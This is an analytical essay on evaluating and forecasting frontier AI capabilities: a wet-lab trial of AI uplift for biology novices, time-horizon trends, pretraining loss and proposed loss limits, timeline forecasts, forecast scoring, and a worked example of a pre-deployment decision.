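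Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4, which is the same model's estimate for completing all three core tasks. The combined analysis uses more of the data than the main outcome, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results, so it deserves some caution.

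### What the trial could have missed

The main result is compatible with a large effect. At the upper end of the interval, AI would have raised the success rate by 6.9 points, roughly doubling it from 6.6% to about 13.5%. Taken alone, the AI group's four successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 13%. The trial was therefore too small to settle a claim like the earlier hypothetical one, that novices succeed 10% of the time with a model and 5% without it. By the usual standards, detecting that difference would take about 430 people in each group.

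Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the 6.6% rate they found in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. With so few successes, two more in the AI group would have changed the ratio of success rates from 0.79 to 1.18.

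The trial is much more informative about very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety. The trial's 95% interval for the ratio has an upper limit of 2.62, which rules out a fivefold increase for these novices and models under these conditions. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing whether an effect lies within limits set in advance, not just reporting that there was no significant difference. This trial would support a claim that uplift was below 10 points, but not that it was below 5. A developer who cites the trial as reassurance should therefore state how much uplift would be dangerous.

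The laboratory tasks were easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. But they had only eight weeks and couldn't ask anyone for help. A determined attacker might have more time and motivation than a student volunteer.

The trial also didn't include trained biologists, who may gain more from AI because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs wrote plans for catastrophic biological scenarios. The plans scored an average of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, a significant difference, but the judges considered none fully viable. That trial involved newer AI and no laboratory work, so its result doesn't contradict the one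 for novices.

### How well forecasters predicted the trial

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI | Difference |
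|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

All three differences lie above the trial's 95% interval, which ends at 6.9 points, so chance in a small trial probably doesn't explain the whole error. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates. But their medians imply that AI would make success only 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists seem to have overestimated novices' abilities more than AI's effect, though with only 17 virologists this is far from certain.

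The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel's baseline for a similar event. But o3 had by then met the condition that the earlier panel had associated with a 1.5% risk. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

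Parry and colleagues also asked their panel how the risk would change if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. That is roughly a twofold rise in risk for a fivefold increase in laboratory success, whereas the earlier panel had given a fivefold rise for a high score on a written test. Different people answered differently worded questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, a laboratory result is much closer to the harm than a test score is, so one would expect it to raise the risk estimate more. The earlier panel probably assumed that a high VCT score would come with a lot of practical ability.

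Forecasters in the two surveys therefore made opposite errors. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to reach a high test score, but to give novices much more practical help than it did. A generally higher or lower opinion of AI would correct one error and worsen the other. They misjudged how much practical help a given score would bring. The errors may partly cancel in an estimate of the risk of catastrophe, since the first makes the risk look too low and the second too high, but that is a poor reason to trust the estimate.

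After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. The forecasters agreed closely, but nobody could predict a trial of this size so precisely, because each additional success in a group of 77 changes the rate by 1.3 points. The forecasters may also have relied too heavily on one result from older models.

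### Why high scores gave novices so little help

Some of the benefit of AI is lost even before laboratory work begins. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology tasks that need only a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But they did worse than the AI models did alone, so they must have ignored some good answers or asked questions that produced bad ones.

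The laboratory trial shows signs of the same problem. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although one might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. But Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that heavier users of AI did better at cell culture, so more use might not have improved the results.

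A common explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. The trial only partly supports this explanation. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it depends on such skill. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection. The cell culture result fits that view, but the low success rates on the other core tasks suggest that inexperience, bad advice or lack of time still stopped most participants.

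Bad advice now looks like a larger part of the explanation than it first did. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the cloning task, which begins with planning on a computer. The original analysis recorded that 56 people requested the right materials and only 12 of them completed the task, which seemed to show that most had failed at the bench. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

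If all 60 people who requested materials had planned correctly and then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That would be 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because those who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, cloning was a bottleneck. More people in the AI group than in the internet group succeeded at the other two core tasks, but slightly fewer succeeded at cloning.

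Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift. This is reasonable as an inference about the advice, but only another trial can show whether better advice helps novices succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues are not entirely neutral, since SecureBio, which carried out the reanalysis with the research organisation RAND, helped create the VCT.

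Active Site attributes the low overall success rate to the need to pass three hard tasks, which means the probabilities multiply. If success at each task were independent, only about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual rates were roughly three and five times as high, so the same people tended to succeed repeatedly. This is partly due to the study's design, because nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at cell culture. But people who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed at cell culture, with or without AI. An average across novices may therefore understate the danger from the most able ones.

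### Trials take longer than releases

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026. Participants did most of their work with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available to them on 7 August, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the trial ended. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month that the results were published, and its time horizon on METR's software tasks was several times as long as o3's. Progress in software may not carry over to biology, but the trial couldn't establish that the models on sale when the results came out were harmless.

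In a post that METR (2026) published the next day, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, explains why this is hard to avoid. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models appeared while it was running. Righetti thinks later trials could be quicker, now that researchers have learned how to run one.

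Cost is less of an obstacle than one might expect, and Righetti describes skilled staff as the scarcer resource. According to Righetti, the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, an older set of biology questions unrelated to the similarly named test of laboratory decisions. Benchmarks can be run again on new models, but once models outperform experts on them, developers can no longer use them to help rule out a risk, as they once did.

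Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months, with developers using benchmarks to test each model in between. The trials would show whether benchmark scores still reflect how much help models give in practice. If a trial revealed a problem, the developer could strengthen the safeguards on a model it had already released. As Righetti acknowledges, this works only if the release is in some sense reversible and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. It would not work for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall the weights once they are public.

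METR says adding another model to a trial is straightforward because most of the costs are fixed. This holds if participants can choose among the models, as they could in 2025, but such a trial can't show how much each model helped. Comparing models would require a separate group for each, and the 2025 trial was already too small to compare two groups reliably.

### Predicting uplift from benchmarks

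Vaccaro and colleagues propose using the results of past trials to estimate the uplift from new models. Researchers would record each tested model's benchmark scores *B*₁ to *B*ₙ and its uplift *U*, expressed as a ratio, and then fit an equation of the form

*U* = β₁*B*₁ + β₂*B*₂ + … + βₙ*B*ₙ.

Each β is the change in expected uplift when a benchmark score rises by one point. A developer could put a new model's scores into the equation within hours and run a human trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit. Biology and hacking would have separate equations, since different abilities matter in each.

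The idea is attractive because it would make each expensive trial useful for later models. Vaccaro and colleagues present it as a first step and haven't fitted the equation, for which very little data exists so far. They list nine earlier comparisons of people with and without AI on harmful tasks, eight of them in biology or related fields. Four give no usable figure for uplift, and most of the rest measure written plans or answers.

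The existing ratios also vary with the task. In one Anthropic trial, Claude Opus 4 improved people's plans for acquiring biological weapons by a factor of 2.5. In another, on reconstructing a virus, its ratio was 1.82, compared with 1.97 for its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. Changing the task therefore affected the ratio more than changing the model did. With so few results and several benchmarks, many ways of weighting the benchmarks would fit the past data about equally well but give different predictions for the next model.

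Even an equation that fits the past trials well would be least reliable for new leading models, where developers need it most. These models usually score higher than any model in the trials, so the equation has to extrapolate. A straight line also can't represent a bottleneck. If wrong advice at one step stops most novices, models may improve on every benchmark without much effect on novices' success until one gets that step right and many more novices succeed. The cloning results suggest something like this could happen.

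Laboratory trials would provide better data than written ones, but each provides very little. The 2025 trial let people switch between models, so it gives one imprecise estimate for the mix of models they used. If researchers ran two trials a year and tested one model in each, they would need five years to collect ten results, and the oldest would be for models that hardly anyone still used.

For now, the proposal is more useful for deciding which models to test than for declaring any of them safe. A high predicted uplift would be a good reason to run a trial or prepare safeguards, but a low one would mean little while nobody knows how large the equation's errors are. Developers could record benchmark scores for every model used in a trial and publish a prediction before each trial's results are known, which would show over time whether the method works.

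Predicting uplift from test scores may also work better with different benchmarks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test of how well models interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes other new tests, including one of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. These tests are plausible predictors of uplift because they resemble laboratory work more than written questions do, though the VCT also seemed plausible in 2025. Researchers would have to give the same models to novices and compare the novices' results with the test scores to find out whether the new tests predict uplift better.

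## Forecasting the abilities of a system not yet built

All the tests described so far need a finished model. But companies decide whether to pay for a training run, and governments decide which rules to write, long before the model exists, so they need an estimate of what it will be able to do. Some forecasters extend a trend in past test results. Others predict how well the new model will predict text and try to infer its abilities from that. Still others rely on expert judgement, often organised in a simulation.

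### Extending a trend

If the longest time horizon today is *h*₀ and it doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be

*h* = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

Kinniment and colleagues put the longest horizon of any public model in November 2026 at about 27 hours, on new tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, their latest estimate, it will reach about 270 hours a year later, or nearly seven working weeks. If it doubles every seven months, as METR originally estimated for 2019 to 2025, it will reach about 90 hours, or just over two working weeks.

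| Time from now | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 86 hours | 49 hours |
| 1 year | 272 hours | 89 hours |
| 2 years | 2,740 hours | 291 hours |

The two forecasts differ by less than a factor of two after six months and by more than a factor of nine after two years. An error in the starting level matters less. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is only 1.2 doublings, so at the faster rate it would change the date of any milestone, however distant, by about four months.

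Extending a trend line into the future assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep having the same effect, and that the line has the right shape. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. METR rejected an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would imply very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to predict a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that progress will never level off.

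Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of AI capability. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the later data, mainly up to six months ahead. On three measures, including METR's time horizon, the best forecast came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the later data nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on them. Progress had not accelerated on the fourth measure, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

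Curves that nearly match over six months can diverge widely later. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The time horizon after a year would be about 390 hours, compared with 270 if the doubling time stayed constant, and few tests could detect that difference. But infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months (3.6 ÷ 0.1), so the formula would give an infinite time horizon after three years.

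The recent rate could also be temporary. A forum comment, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, suggested that horizons had grown faster because developers were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning until it used about as much computing power as pretraining, the first stage of training. Growth would then return to the older rate, and the faster period would have brought the trend forward by less than a year. The comment dates from the time of GPT-5. METR's newer figures show no return to the older rate so far, but they come from different tasks, so they don't rule it out.

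Even a correct forecast of the time horizon does not establish what a model with that horizon could do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness of their own earlier method. They wanted to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, but they couldn't say what time horizon AI would need for that, or whether any finite one would be enough. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At the four-month doubling time he was using, that change alone would bring the predicted date forward by about six months.

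Very long time horizons may not mean much. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra observes that an hour of debugging can't usefully be split between several people, but a month-long project divides quite well and a year-long one should nearly always be divided. If so, AI agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size by dividing the work among themselves. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months. But if it worked even partly, the step from 90 to 270 hours would matter less than it appears to.

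### From loss to abilities

A forecaster can also start from the training process. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its pretraining loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, and its logarithm is the loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 per token corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

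Loss is unusually predictable. Researchers train a series of small models and fit a curve such as

*L* = *aC*^(−*b*) + *c*,

where *C* is the computing power used in training and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes. They can then read off the loss of a much larger model. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes the best-known case. Using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss on a sample of the company's own code.

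OpenAI also successfully predicted an ability, the rate at which GPT-4 would solve programming problems. This forecast needed larger models, with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the company reported it for only a subset of the problems. The same report describes a task where the trend was misleading, in which models had to judge whether a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

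The inference from loss to abilities is weaker partly because a smooth improvement in prediction can produce an abrupt improvement on a task. Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right. If its error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, its chance of finishing rises from 8% to 61%. A forecaster who knew the future loss exactly would still need to know how many steps the task has and how the error rate per step depends on the loss.

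A second problem is that developers improve models after pretraining, and a forecast based on loss can miss those gains. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Developers used to keep their loss figures secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publishes the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which was not in the training data. It argues that developers should use loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and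 a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70.

That last statement is the weaker kind of forecast. It gives a narrow range for the loss but names no task, so nobody could later show that it was wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. His remark appears in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase.

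In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Forecasts depend heavily on which line is used. A fall in loss from 0.76, where the mathematical results began, to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one.

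The old rate averages two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as much as the slow line predicts for three and a half years, and then hardly changed. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and concludes that the company's progress between them came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

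The new rate may have a fairly ordinary explanation. In a forum thread, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) writes that it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model code-named Spud appeared at about the time of the break, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and extending it for another year would be a mistake. gw claims only that METR should have considered this explanation, not that it is definitely true. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the curve could instead be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

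Broader capability indices show no matching break in 2026. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that this might be because models differ in how much they gain from writing additional output tokens before they answer. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis, with less review than its usual reports. For now, the faster fall in loss is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved in 2026 and weaker evidence that overall capability will grow faster in 2027.

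### Limiting loss

Pachocki wants developers to use loss to decide when to slow down, as well as to forecast. Each would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, revise them over time, and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested using Pachocki's measure for these limits.

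A developer can forecast loss before a training run starts, so a limit on loss could stop a dangerous model from being built, while a limit on test scores applies only once there is a model to test. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks a limit on loss is much better than one on computing power, because developers now gain a lot from using the same computing power more efficiently.

But a model's loss doesn't show how its abilities compare with people's. A limit on AI's lead over humans needs that comparison, and predicting the next token of computer code isn't something people do or need to do well. To base the limit on loss, somebody would have to work out what a model at each level of loss could do compared with skilled people, which is the step forecasters find hardest.

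Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to work on shared measures, and called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But he thinks a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic also points out that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, and that developers held at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods. They might then advance quickly once the limit rose.

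The objection about reinforcement learning can be roughly quantified. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose over time 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95% interval, 35% to 75%). If the same ratio held for the leading closed models, whose scores have recently risen by about 14 points a year, their scores could still rise by about 7 points a year under a fixed limit on loss.

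Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, but warns that the result may not apply to closed models. The true effect could be smaller, since companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. It could be larger if open-weight developers now learn partly from the outputs of stronger closed models, because a shared limit would leave fewer stronger models to learn from.

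Kaplan's objections are convincing against a limit on loss alone, but less so against Pachocki's proposal, which also includes other measurements. A developer could, for instance, respond to a forecast of unusually low loss by preparing more tests and better security before training, without assuming that a model with loss just above the limit is safe.

### Judgement and scenario models

Surveys are the simplest way to collect expert judgement, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss a large survey of AI researchers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of forecasting methods. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, it was 2116. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than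 the one from a survey a year before. Different wordings of the same question can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. These surveys show how widely opinion varies, but their median dates are not reliable enough for a planner to treat as measurements.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, has a simulation in which AI speeds up AI research. Its forecasters make their judgements explicit by choosing ranges for the unknown quantities. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

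The forecast changed sharply within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, all the forecasters thought this AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028.

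The main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In their August simulations, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

They responded partly by filtering. They kept the old model, discarded every simulated future in which AI wasn't speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and looked at when the AI researcher arrived in the rest. The median was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later. They compared these results with simpler extrapolations:

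| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulation, filtered to match the November speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

Agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several use the same METR estimate or Anthropic's own figures. An error in either would skew every method that uses it. When something happens that a model assigned a 4% probability, the model may be wrong, and filtering for its most extreme runs doesn't fix it. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no strong conclusions.

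They acknowledge other problems too. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate well.

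METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI. The commenter nostalgebraist disputes that explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread begun two years before METR's estimate. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why the second change shouldn't be the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later at Anthropic. If it is, the trend should now continue at its new rate without accelerating further. METR's reasons are redacted, so readers can't weigh them against this alternative.

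Even if METR is right, whether the speed-up grows depends on how research works. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are equally important. Progress in algorithms then grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks this help may well grow faster than that, and notes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Nobody has yet observed the speed-up for long enough to see whether it compounds.

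Modellers who start from similar assumptions can also reach dates that are years apart. In February 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa published a simplified version of the AI Futures model with only eight parameters. According to METR's *Notes*, it predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Kwa's forecast predates the new evidence, so it doesn't directly contradict the November one.

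### Comparing forecasts with results

The AI Futures Project has also checked its earlier work. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares measurable predictions from the scenario with what had happened by early 2026. It estimates that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a change predicted within 12 months would take about 18. By July, further data had raised the figure to about 75%.

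The result depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% when they averaged over categories of prediction, and a mean of 75% or a median of 84% when they counted each prediction equally. In November the same group found that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. These findings can both be true, since a forecaster may expect benchmark scores to rise faster than they do and still underestimate how much AI will help researchers.

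Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how hard it can be to establish what happened. On 14 January she predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest measured so far was about five hours. Two doublings would make that about 20 hours, but her median was 24 because the trend might have sped up. She gave a 60% chance to a result between 15 and 40 hours, her 20th and 80th percentiles.

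Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take the number literally, but the model had succeeded at least once on 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. In March she wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

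METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her January median and far below her March guess. This may not mean that she should have kept her first forecast, because METR changed the tasks in between, and people's times on the new ones are mostly estimates. A model's horizon can differ greatly between sets of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to another collection of coding problems and puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure for the same model, although its doubling time of 4.8 months is similar to METR's.

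The old tasks can't settle the matter either. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called even its enlarged set nearly saturated by February. When METR introduced that set, it reported that only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had measured human completion times. Extending the trend from Opus 4.6's 12 hours instead gives about 96 hours by the end of December if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and about 35 hours if it is seven months. The first figure supports the March guess, and the second falls inside the January range. The January forecast was probably too low for the tasks Cotra had in mind, but the published figures don't prove it.

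In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had himself predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

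This is good evidence that forecasters as a group were too cautious about benchmarks and revenue. It would be stronger if the questions were independent, but if AI improves faster than people expect, forecasts of mathematics scores, coding scores and revenue will all be too low. The evidence also doesn't justify raising every forecast. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, and *AI 2027* overestimated progress in its quantitative predictions.

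### Writing a forecast that can be scored

Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks forecasts whose outcomes are known, so there is little basis for judging how reliable forecasters are. More precise wording would help, as in this invented example: "There is a 40% chance that by 31 December 2027 METR will have published a 50% time horizon of at least 270 hours for a public model, using its November 2026 tasks. If METR stops using those tasks, the forecast is void."

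The example names a quantity, a source, a date and a probability. Its last sentence deals with the problem that affected Cotra's forecast. Tests tend to become unusable just when models improve quickly, so if forecasters choose the simplest solution and void every affected question, the remaining ones will make progress look slower than it was. A better rule would name in advance a second measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the score that would count as a yes.

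The November forecast from the AI Futures Project would be harder to score. No company is likely to face a choice between employing only AI researchers and employing only human researchers who work without AI, so someone would have to judge which it would prefer. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Unless the forecasters say in advance what would count as one, they could blame a miss on a minor delay. They could make the forecast easier to check by adding a prediction about something visible, such as the share of a company's research projects that no person directs.

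For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The January forecast implied a 20% chance that the time horizon would exceed 40 hours, and its score depends on which tasks are used to measure the horizon. If those tasks give a final figure of 27 hours, the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, which is very good. If they give 96 hours, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50%.

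Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*, their expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. The logarithmic rule has the same property but penalizes confident mistakes more severely. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad score.

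A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Judging forecasters requires many questions, preferably on different subjects and in different years, and a simple baseline for comparison. For time horizons, the obvious baseline is the trend line. An expert whose forecasts score no better than a straight line extended from the last two years of data has added nothing to the trend, however detailed the reasoning.

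## Deciding before deployment on incomplete evidence

A developer with a finished model has to choose whether to release it freely, release it with extra safeguards or hold it back. Test results and forecasts aren't enough to make this choice, because it also depends on how bad the harm would be and how serious the drawbacks of the precaution are.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer suspects that its new model can guide a novice through making a weapon. If the model has this ability and the developer releases it unprotected, the expected harm is 1,000 units. A precaution, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, costs 10 units whether or not the ability is present. For simplicity, assume that it prevents all of the harm. If *p* is the probability that the model has the ability, the precaution is worth its cost when

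1,000*p* > 10,

which means when *p* is above 1%.

The developer starts with a probability of 5%, based on earlier models, and then runs a test. The test gives a false alarm for 10% of models that lack the ability. If it catches a share *d* of the models that have it, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the ability is present despite a negative result:

0.05(1 − *d*) / (0.05(1 − *d*) + 0.95 × 0.9).

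| | Test catches 90% | Test catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the ability after a negative result | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Probability of the ability after a positive result | 32% | 21% |
| Expected cost of taking the precaution only after a positive result | 6.4 | 26.2 |

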